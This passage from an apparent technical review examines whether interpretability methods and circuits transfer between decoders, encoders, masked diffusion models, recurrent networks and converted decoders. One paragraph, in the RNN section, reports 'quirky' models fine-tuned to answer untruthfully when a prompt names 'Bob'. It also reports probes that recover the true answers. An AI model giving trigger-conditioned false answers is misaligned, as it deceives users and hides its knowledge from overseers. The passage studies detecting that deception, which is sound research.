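$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{right token} \mid \text{repeated text}) - \log p(\text{right token} \mid \text{unrepeated text}).$$

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. For the diffusion model, the researchers masked tokens in the second copy to test copying from earlier text, and in the first copy to test copying from later text.

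One-layer models scored near zero in both families. In models with two or three layers, induction appeared abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, somewhat sooner in the diffusion models. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats when the answer came earlier in the text and 4.07 nats when it came later, a test that has no equivalent for decoders.

The diffusion model's advantage depends on seeing both sides of the gap. When only the four neighbours on the left were visible, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23 nats, about a 9-fold increase in the right token's probability, while the autoregressive model scored 3.46 nats, about a 32-fold increase. With four neighbours visible on each side, the diffusion model scored 4.39 nats, about an 80-fold increase. The source copy was fully visible in both conditions, and extra masks far from the gap kept the total number of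 masks the same.

The diffusion model's weaker one-sided copying could have several causes. Under Catruna and Radoi's schedule, its loss covers about 36% of tokens on average, while the autoregressive loss covers nearly all of them. The diffusion model also has to split the same number of heads between left and right neighbours.

#### How the circuit works

The diffusion model's circuit has three steps:

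1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about the left neighbour to each hidden state, and a next-token head adds information about the right neighbour. The states at the gap and at "Lovelace" now both record "Ada" on the left and "met" on the right.
2. In the second layer, induction heads at the gap attend to positions with matching neighbours. Some of these heads match the left neighbour and others the right.
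3. The induction heads copy the token at the matching position, which makes "Lovelace" more likely at the gap.

None of these steps depends on which copy comes first, so the same circuit can fill the gap in "Ada ___ met Babbage before Ada Lovelace met Byron". Each pathway can copy from earlier or later text, since "previous" and "next" refer only to the neighbours it compares.

Catruna and Radoi checked the second step in the weights. They first converted the models so that normalisation became a fixed scaling, which lets a hidden state split exactly into a sum of parts $c^a$: the token vector, the position vector and the output of each first-layer head. An induction head's match between gap $i$ and source $j$ then splits into one term for every pair of parts:

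$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_a \sum_b \big(c_i^a W_Q\big)\big(c_j^b W_K\big)^\top,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce queries and keys and $d$ is their length. In every induction head they selected, the largest term was the one in which the same neighbour head supplied both the query and the key. It was between 2.7 and 8.3, while every other term was below 2.4. In the standard account of decoders, the query comes mainly from the visible token's own vector, and only the key needs an earlier head.

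The third step is less exact. In one representative head, attending to a token tended to raise that token's score at the gap, but only about one source token in five got the highest score in the vocabulary.

#### What happens without each head

To test whether the heads matter, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average output on text without repetition. The table gives the scores of the six converted models and how far each score fell, in nats.

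| Layers and run | Answer earlier | Answer later | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, A | 3.59 | 3.70 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| 2, B | 3.54 | 3.82 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| 2, C | 3.88 | 3.84 | 2.47 | 1.88 |
| 3, A | 4.73 | 4.85 | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| 3, B | 4.67 | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 |
| 3, C | 4.51 | 4.48 | 3.00 | 2.16 |

Every run had one dominant head of each kind, though not at the same place in the layer. The two drops can add up to more than the whole score because both pathways feed the same copying step.

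A second test put the two pathways in conflict. The models had to fill a gap between X and Y, and the text contained token A preceded by X in one place and token B followed by Y in another. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. They favoured B without the previous-token head and A without the next-token head, so either pathway can steer the answer by itself.

Weaker heads attend two positions away. The score was 2.28 when only one neighbour on each side of the gap matched the source and 4.29 when two did, and longer matches added almost nothing. Removing one of these heads worsened performance by 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

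By the standard set for mechanism transfer, the encoder has much of the decoder's induction circuit: a previous-token head, a later head that uses its output, and a copying step. The next-token pathway and the way the encoder builds its query are different. Catruna and Radoi changed attention and objective together, but the causes of these differences are fairly clear. Copying from later text requires bidirectional attention. The encoder builds its query from neighbours because of the mask token, so a model with causal attention that learned to fill gaps would presumably have to do the same.

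It is still unknown whether the same circuit exists in large diffusion models with feed-forward blocks, or whether it handles examples in ordinary language. Models converted from decoders start with the decoder's circuit, so they may end up with a different circuit from models trained from scratch.

#### A feature that decoders don't need

The diffusion models also represented the share of the whole text that was masked, although their input didn't include it explicitly. A linear probe couldn't predict this share from a single input vector, but after the first layer's attention it explained 82% to 91% of the variation, at both masked and visible positions. A single attention head could compute the share in much the same way that a decoder can count positions without position encodings. If the head attends equally to all $n$ tokens, and its value is 1 at mask tokens and 0 elsewhere, it outputs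 $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of masks.

The models use the share of masked text when making predictions. Adding masks far from a gap made predictions at the gap less certain, even though the words around it stayed the same. When the researchers copied the masked-share direction from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, predictions moved 13% to 88% of the way towards the heavily masked case, about 40% on average. A random direction of equal size had little effect. A steering vector built from texts with different amounts of masking could therefore change a diffusion model's confidence by accident, a side effect with no obvious counterpart in a decoder.

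### Where a model stores a fact

Matched training also lets researchers control which facts a model sees and how often. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained decoders from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

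A decoder could memorise every biography and still fail the questions. The table shows how the accuracy of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 depended on its training text.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One wording, standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
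| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer, just before each fact in a biography, to predict all the facts still to come. When the model had seen one biography per person, with the facts in the standard order, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the token right before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta", and the person's name alone wasn't enough. When it had seen five differently worded biographies per person, with the facts in random orders, probes could predict all six facts before the first one appeared. The accuracy of a second probe, applied to an input containing only a name, closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions.

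Training on varied text about some people also raised accuracy on others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each, accuracy on people with a single, randomly ordered biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. So where a decoder stores a fact depends on the rest of its training text, even if the text about that fact stays the same. Comparing BERT and Llama by probing them at a person's name is therefore partly a comparison of their training data.

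#### The bidirectional version

To test whether the problem came from reading left to right, Allen-Zhu and Li removed the causal mask from the same GPT-2 design and trained it to predict the 15% of words that were hidden, using nearly twice as many training steps. They added one mask token to each question for every token in the answer, which revealed the answer's length to the model.

The bidirectional model depended less on the order of the facts. It answered questions about birth dates and subjects well but did poorly on the other facts, however varied the biographies were. The results of the probe on the name again tracked the model's accuracy on the questions, so this method transfers from decoders to encoders even though the pattern of success differs.

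Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failures to the masked loss. When "WA" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the model can restore it most easily from "Bellevue", so training does little to connect "WA" with the person. The model has to use the person's name to predict the month, day or year of a birth date, because none of these can be inferred from the others. The same is true of most subjects of study, because they are a single word.

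A rough calculation suggests that the failure may be specific to BERT's low masking rate. When training hides one word of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the chance that it also hides the other three is $0.15^3$, or about 0.3%. The model almost never practises producing the whole name from nothing, which is exactly what the question requires. With LLaDA's random masking share $t$ and its $1/t$ weighting, the equivalent figure is

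$$\int_0^1 t^3\, dt = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Masked diffusion training should therefore do much more to teach a model to link long answers to a name. The experiment includes no masked diffusion model, so it's safer to apply its result to BERT-style training than to bidirectional models in general.

### The Ettin pairs

The studies above used small models or artificial text. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched encoders and decoders that can compete with released models. Their suite, Ettin, has six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoder and decoder of each size have the same layers, training data and training schedule, and differ only in attention and training objective. Most pairs were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest on a third of that. The encoders scored higher on GLUE than ModernBERT, the released encoder whose recipe they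 follow. The 1-billion-parameter decoder outscored Llama 3.2 1B on average.

Weller and colleagues then switched each finished model's attention type and continued training it on the other objective. This stage used 50 billion tokens, again cut to a third for the largest models. The table gives results for two sizes on MNLI (sentence inference) and retrieval (ranking search results), and the last column gives the average score on ten tasks that usually suit decoders.

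| Size | Model | MNLI | Retrieval | Decoder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | Encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| 400M | Encoder, then trained as a decoder | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| 400M | Decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 400M | Decoder, then trained as an encoder | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| 1B | Encoder | 91.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| 1B | Encoder, then trained as a decoder | 90.5 | 40.8 | 52.2 |
| 1B | Decoder | 89.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
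| 1B | Decoder, then trained as an encoder | 89.0 | 43.2 | 52.5 |

The encoders did better on MNLI and retrieval, and the decoders did better on generative tasks. The 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI. Weller and colleagues conclude that continued training doesn't make up for starting with the wrong objective for a task.

That holds for MNLI, but the retrieval results are more mixed. At 1 billion parameters, continued training closed over 90% of the retrieval gap between decoder and encoder, and at 17 million the converted decoder was very slightly ahead. At all six sizes, the two models that started as encoders had the best MNLI scores, while the two that finished as encoders had the best retrieval scores. Some abilities therefore seem to depend mainly on a model's early training and others on its final form. If the same is true of internal features,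 knowing that a model is now an encoder won't be enough to predict probing results.

The results on decoder tasks need more careful interpretation because the encoders had to answer in an unusual way, by repeatedly filling the first of three mask tokens at the end of the text. Weller and colleagues note that encoders did better on some tasks that resemble classification, such as the ARC science questions, where the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 and the decoder 33.6. But at 1 billion parameters, the decoder scored 39.7 and the encoder 37.3.

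Another experiment gave results more favourable to switching objectives. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found in 2025 that next-token training followed by masked training produced better encoders than masked training alone, for the same amount of computing. They used only 100 billion tokens, and Weller and colleagues suggest that next-token training has an advantage when data are limited because its loss covers every token. The 2026 paper notes that neither study analyses why switching sometimes helps.

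The Ettin paper does examine one difference in behaviour. Given sentences with a missing pronoun, the encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders. But the encoders filled a masked slot, while the decoders' answer was whichever complete sentence they assigned the highest probability, so the difference in method could account for part of the gap.

No published study seems to have probed or steered the Ettin pairs, although they are well suited to comparing encoders with decoders. Weller and colleagues released the training data in order and more than 200 checkpoints for each model. Researchers could repeat Li and Subramani's survey on the pairs without confounding from size, data or tokenizer, and use the checkpoints to see when in training any difference appears. The models trained on both objectives would help separate the effects of early training from those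 of a model's current design.

### Changing the network and keeping the objective

The reverse experiment keeps left-to-right prediction and replaces the transformer. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) tested three interpretability methods used on decoders on Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory, called its state, which it updates at each token instead of attending back to earlier tokens. The most closely matched models were Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, a decoder of similar size trained on the same text.

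One test repeated the work on "quirky" models, which are fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt contains "Alice" and untruthfully when it contains "Bob". The researchers fine-tuned both models on 11 such tasks. The table, from the 2024 version, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, shows the average AUROC across the tasks for probes that tried to recover the true answers to hard questions in Bob prompts.

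| Probe | Training examples | Mamba | BTLM (decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between average true and false states | Alice's easy questions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

CCS fell almost to chance in both networks when its training data included all the questions, much as it had in the original decoders.

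The tuned lens also worked on both recurrent designs. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers it mostly returned the input token, which the researchers attribute to Mamba using the same matrix for input and output. Transformers can also share this matrix, so the behavior isn't a sign of recurrence.

Steering with a difference of means had modest effects, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. The larger RWKV model responded less than Llama 2 7B but more consistently. Paulo and colleagues could also steer a recurrent network by changing its state, though combining this with ordinary steering increased the effect only slightly.

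These methods probably transferred so easily because they rely mostly on features that Mamba and RWKV share with transformer decoders. Each layer still adds to a running hidden state, that state still depends only on earlier tokens, and the model still predicts the next one. A decoder's last token is therefore more like Mamba's last token than like an unmasked word in BERT, although BERT is also a transformer. Circuits may not transfer as easily, and Paulo and colleagues didn't examine them. Mamba has no attention heads, so if it copies from repeated text, it must use different parts.

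## Decoders converted into bidirectional models

Researchers can get a closely related pair of models with 7 billion parameters or more by converting a finished decoder, which takes less compute than matched training. The two models have the same layers, vocabulary and starting weights, so researchers can examine the same network before and after it becomes bidirectional.

### How to convert a decoder

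The first step in converting a decoder is to remove the causal mask, which lets each position attend to every other without adding or changing any weights. In *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026), the causal mask is the only architectural difference between the original decoder and the diffusion model made from it. But the decoder was trained without seeing later tokens, so it needs more training, usually on text with masked tokens.

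Many conversions keep the decoder's one-token shift, in which the hidden state at position $i$ predicts token $i+1$. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, kept it when they converted Qwen2.5-7B into Dream. In "The capital of Ireland is ___", Dream predicts the missing word from its state at "is". A researcher who reads Dream's hidden state at the mask token, as one would with BERT, gets the state that predicts the word after the gap. Other conversions drop the shift. *BYOD* (2026), for example, trains its models to predict each masked word at the word's own position.

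Teams disagree about how fast to make the change. Bie and colleagues widened their blocks in stages because, they warn, switching objectives abruptly often makes training unstable and badly damages what the decoder had learned. Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, made DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B by letting each token attend to a growing random selection of later tokens. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) objects that a random selection gives the model incomplete and possibly misleading context. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) reports that ending with full bidirectional attention moves the weights further from the original decoder's than ending with block-wise attention does.

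### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

Dream has the same size and tokenizer as Qwen2.5 and started from its weights, so these factors can't explain differences between the two models. But Dream was also trained on another 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code, compared with fewer than 200 billion for Gong and colleagues' DiffuLLaMA. A difference between Dream and Qwen2.5 could therefore come from the extra training, the new objective, bidirectional attention or the new way of generating text. A copy of Qwen2.5 trained on the same extra tokens with next-token prediction would help separate the effect of the extra training from the others, but this control is missing.

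Extra training alone can change how a decoder works internally. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning changed which connections mattered for a task, mostly in the middle layers and hardly at all in the earliest ones.

*PreDiff-LM* (2026) kept attention causal within the prompt and made it bidirectional only within the text to be generated. Compared with a matched control, this lowered perplexity from 34.1 to 28.7. The comparison isolates one effect of attention on performance, but it does not show how the change affects the model's internal mechanisms.

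### Four tasks in two converted models

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. They used four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to ___" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** completing "The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year ___" with a later year.
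- **Countdown:** combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) to make 24.
- **Infilling:** restoring a missing phrase, as in "The chef chopped the ___ and added them to the boiling soup."

They classed the first two tasks as causal, because earlier text is enough to solve them, and the other two as global. They based this on whether Dream became more certain of a token when it could also use the text after it.

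To find out which parts of a model matter for a task, the researchers treated the model as a graph. The nodes are mainly attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from node $u$ to a later node $v$ because $v$ reads a hidden state that includes what $u$ added. They scored each edge with a method called EAP-IG, which compares the original input with an altered one, such as the same sentence with different names:

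$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \bar g_v.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two inputs, and $\bar g_v$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to $v$'s input, averaged over several points between them. The product estimates how much the answer's score would change if only this edge carried the altered value.

The researchers kept the 1,000 strongest edges in each model and measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two sets combined. For indirect object identification, the overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream is 0.193, which means they share about 324 of 1,676 distinct edges.

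Their depth measure is the average layer, weighted by the attribution $A_\ell$ in each layer:

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}.$$

In the table, the shared edges are worked out from the published overlaps. Arrows run from the original decoder to the converted model.

| Task | Pair | Accuracy (%) | Overlap | Shared edges | Centre (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
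| Indirect object | Qwen2.5, Dream | 95.6 → 90.2 | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 97.2 → 87.6 | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5, Dream | 96.2 → 91.8 | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 94.3 → 83.2 | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 23.6 → 47.7 | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 25.3 → 32.2 | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
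| Infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 63.2 → 75.3 | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 64.0 → 69.5 | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the decoder's pathways on causal tasks but reorganises them on global tasks, where computation moves to earlier layers. They analysed only the examples that both models in a pair solved, about 20% of those in Countdown. The results therefore don't cover problems that only the converted model can solve, where a new mechanism seems most likely.

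### How much is preserved

Countdown fits the conclusion well in both pairs, but the other tasks fit less well. Even for indirect object identification, the supposedly preserved task, two-thirds of Dream's strongest edges weren't among Qwen2.5's. Dream shares more edges with Qwen2.5 on infilling, a global task, than on indirect object identification. Among the 100 most important components, the overlap was 0.105 for indirect object identification and 0.429 for infilling. Processing for greater-than, the other causal task, moved four to six layers earlier.

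These overlaps are hard to interpret without baselines. A 7-billion-parameter model has at least several hundred thousand possible edges, so two random sets of 1,000 would share only about one to three. Even the 16 shared edges on Countdown are more than chance. But some connections, such as those from the last layers to the output, probably matter for most tasks, so the overlap between two different tasks in Qwen2.5 would be a better lower baseline.

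The upper baseline, the overlap between circuits when the model has not changed, may be far below 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits in the same model from different samples of the same kind of data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two of the method's settings on one Llama model reduced the overlap on a greater-than task to 0.086.

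One model can also have several circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits for identifying indirect objects that had little in common. They found two that each solved the task perfectly on their own but shared only 96 of 2,351 edges (4.1%). Low overlap between the circuits of a decoder and its bidirectional version is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

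The overlap varied considerably in Kong and colleagues' own checks. Altering the indirect object identification sentences in a different way raised it to 0.390. On greater-than, giving Dream four denoising steps instead of two lowered it from 0.290 to 0.168. Infilling scored 0.197 with four steps, so the causal task, greater-than, overlapped less than the global one, infilling.

The appendix also lists the 30 strongest edges for two tasks. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA share 20 of these on indirect object identification and 3 on Countdown, which agrees with the conclusion. Qwen2.5 and Dream show the reverse, sharing 3 on indirect object identification and 12 on Countdown. If 12 of the top 30 match, the overlap among the top 50 must be at least 12/88, or 0.136, but the paper gives a maximum of 0.041 on Countdown for 50 to 1,000 edges. The lists and the overlaps probably come from different versions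 of the analysis.

The researchers describe their edge sets as summaries of the strongest attributions and don't claim they are complete circuits. This caution is justified. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, warns that taking the top edges often leaves components with no input or no output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that EAP-IG circuits needed many more edges than those from another method to reproduce a model's behaviour.

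### Where the attribution moves

The depth results are more stable. The large early shifts on Countdown and infilling appeared in both pairs, persisted when the researchers resampled the prompts, and held for every number of edges they tested.

The centre is an average layer, so it can still mislead. If half of the attribution is in layer 0 and half is in layer 20, the centre is layer 10, which has none. Dream's results on Countdown are somewhat like this. Of its 30 strongest edges, 14 lie within the first two layers, and the other 16 connect layers 21 and above with one another or with the output. None involves layer 4 or 5, although the centre is at 4.8. Dream seems to have gained important connections at the start of the network while keeping others near the end.

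The number of masked tokens could also explain the depth pattern. The answer is one token long for indirect object identification, two for greater-than, three or four for infilling, and 12 or 13 for Countdown. The shift towards earlier layers increases in the same order in both pairs. Filling many gaps may require more computation in the first layers, such as recording which words surround each gap, whether or not the task requires planning. Kong and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps and found that it didn't explain the shift, but they didn't vary answer length separately. Infilling a single token would help distinguish the two explanations.

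The size of the infilling shift is also uncertain. In the main results, which use three denoising steps for Dream, the centre is at layer 3.8. In the check on denoising steps, it is at about layer 10.6 with two or four steps, only three layers earlier than in Qwen2.5. This shift is smaller than the one for greater-than in the same check.

### What the ablations test

Accuracy on indirect object identification fell to 28.1% when the researchers removed the shared edges, compared with 92.4% when they removed the same number of random edges that the models didn't share. This is good evidence that the converted model still uses some of the edges that mattered in the decoder. But shared edges have high attribution by definition, so removing them should do more damage than removing random ones. Removing edges with equally high attribution that are found only in the converted model would test whether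 the inherited ones are especially important.

Switching off the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of a converted model reduced its accuracy on Countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%, while switching off random components or later ones left it at 89.4%. The starting accuracy is much higher than either converted model's score on the full task, so this test presumably used easier or preselected problems. The result shows that these early components are necessary, but not that conversion made them necessary. Later layers also depend on earlier ones in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, so testing the effect of conversion would require running the same ablation on one of those models.

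Kong and colleagues also projected each important component's output into the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5, components often scored one token, such as a particular name, well above the rest, while in Dream the top token stood out less. On the greater-than task, the average gap between a component's top two scores was 3.11 in Qwen2.5 and 0.09 in Dream. But the gap was also small in LLaMA-2, another decoder, at 0.11, so a dominant top token may be a feature of Qwen2.5 more than of decoders in general.

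The evidence on indirect object identification supports the modest claim that the decoder's circuit is partly preserved. After conversion, the important components stay at roughly the same depth, and the model still needs some inherited connections. This doesn't show that the circuit survived intact. To establish that, researchers would need to identify what individual heads do in the decoder and then check that the same heads do it after conversion.

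### Evidence of inheritance from hidden states and weights

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden states and the next layer's. Dream's profile closely followed that of its parent, Qwen2.5. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, similarity stayed above 0.95 through the first 13 layers, a plateau that Dream lacked.

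Dream's resemblance to Qwen2.5 can be consistent with its shift towards early layers on Countdown, because similarity between layers measures how much a layer changes the hidden state overall, and a small change can still be crucial for one task. If Dream inherited Qwen2.5's outlier dimensions, they could also account for part of the resemblance.

Skipping layers gives evidence beyond cosine similarity. With two layers skipped, Qwen2.5 kept about 63% of its performance on average and Dream about 78%, while LLaDA kept over 90% with six skipped. Dream falls between the other two, so conversion seems to have changed how much Dream relies on individual layers.

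The most direct evidence that Dream's weights still work much as they did in Qwen2.5 comes from Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*. Let $A_b$ be the weights of the original decoder, $A_p$ its weights after further training on some skill, and $D_b$ the weights of the converted model. The researchers added the decoder's update to the converted model:

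$$D_{\text{new}} = D_b + \alpha\,(A_p - A_b).$$

Qwen2.5, a decoder, and Dream, a diffusion model, were fine-tuned on the same 100,000 mathematics problems, and the same was done with a pair of coding models. Adding the decoder's update (the change in its weights) to the diffusion model gave much of the benefit of training the diffusion model directly, and sometimes a larger benefit. The update from Qwen2.5's released instruction-tuned version raised Dream's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 19.4 points. *AR-MAP* (2026) uses a similar method to transfer updates from training on human preferences.

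The transfer would be surprising if conversion had scrambled the coordinates that components use to pass information to one another, because the added numbers would then change the wrong things. It doesn't require every circuit to be the same, though. The updates that Qwen2.5 and Dream learned from the same data were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for coding, so comparing weights alone would have made the two kinds of training look unrelated. Yet the updates changed Dream's hidden states in much more similar directions than a random update did.

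### Bidirectional attention with little extra training

Dream's extra training makes it hard to isolate the effect of attention. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, used far less. They turned decoders into text encoders in three steps:

1. They removed the causal mask.
2. They trained the model to restore masked words, predicting each from the position before it. This took 1,000 steps, or about 100 minutes on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model.
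3. They trained the model to give two slightly perturbed readings of a sentence similar vectors, and different sentences dissimilar ones.

The second step trained the models on Wikipedia, which they had presumably already seen, so that they would learn little except how to use later words.

The table shows average scores on 56 text-embedding datasets.

| Model | Causal | Bidirectional, untrained | After step 2 | After step 3 |
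|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 56.2 |

Removing the causal mask badly damaged Llama 3, but the short training more than repaired the damage. The researchers also fitted linear probes for parts of speech, names and phrase boundaries. In the three models they probed, masked training raised the scores on all three tasks above those of the original causal version, by 4% to 5% for phrase boundaries. Differences in model size can't explain these gains, though they could explain the differences Li and Subramani found between BERT and Llama. The gains support the prediction that bidirectional attention makes more information readable at each word, although a causal copy with the same extra training would have been a useful control. Step 3 lowered the word-level scores again, so two encoders made from the same decoder can give different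 probing results.

Another test used sentences with the same beginning but different endings. After masked training, the states of a converted 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA at the shared beginning were enough to distinguish endings with similar meanings from endings with different meanings. This would have been impossible with the causal mask, which prevents states at the beginning from depending on later words.

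#### Mistral's unusual result

Mistral-7B improved as soon as BehnamGhader and colleagues removed its causal mask. To find out why, they ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask and compared the hidden states. In the two LLaMA models they tested, the states had low similarity at almost every layer and position. In Mistral, they were very similar throughout, and this held for other inputs and other versions of Mistral. The researchers speculate, without direct evidence, that Mistral's developers trained it partly with bidirectional attention, for example by letting it attend in both directions within a prompt.

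High cosine similarity could partly reflect a large component that the states share in both conditions, but that wouldn't explain why the embeddings improved. Whatever the cause, Mistral is a poor model to generalise from. *Causal2Vec* (2025) points out that most bidirectional embedding methods are built on it, which limits what they reveal about other decoders.

*Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (2024) removed the causal mask from only some groups of layers. Large decoders became competitive with the best models at labelling words, but small decoders didn't benefit. A finding from a converted model may therefore depend on which layers became bidirectional and on the size of the original model.

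#### Newer conversions

Google's T5Gemma models would let researchers run the same probe on a decoder and on the encoder and decoder initialized from it, but no one seems to have published an interpretability study of these models. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) initializes both halves of an encoder-decoder from the Gemma 2 decoder. The encoder half keeps the same architecture but uses bidirectional attention, while the decoder half stays causal and gains cross-attention. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), which builds on Gemma 3, combines self-attention and cross-attention in one operation, making the decoder half even more like the original.

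*BYOD* applies nearly the same conversion to four model families and compares each result with its exact parent. It freezes the parent's weights and trains only a small set of added ones. Repeating Kong and colleagues' analysis on these models would show whether the differences between Dream and DiffuLLaMA come from their parents or from how their developers converted them.

### Which findings to carry over

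A converted decoder probably keeps a broadly similar pattern across layers and, as the logit lens's success on Dream suggests, the same vocabulary directions. Directions for general properties, such as sentiment or the truth of a statement, may well carry over too, because whole weight updates still work after conversion. An easy test would be to apply a probe or steering vector from Qwen2.5 to Dream without refitting it.

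If a task can be solved from earlier text, the decoder components that help with it are worth testing first in the converted model, but the overlaps are too low to assume that these components are connected the same way in both models. For tasks that require several words to fit together, a circuit found in the decoder is only a hypothesis about the converted model.

Findings that depend directly on the causal mask shouldn't carry over at all. For example, a decoder can't use later words to represent "bank", but that limit disappears once the converted model has learned to use them. Attention maps need to be re-examined too, since Dream's attention sinks move during generation and Qwen2.5's don't. Interventions at a single position also need retesting, because the converted model, like BERT, may hold copies of the same information at earlier positions.
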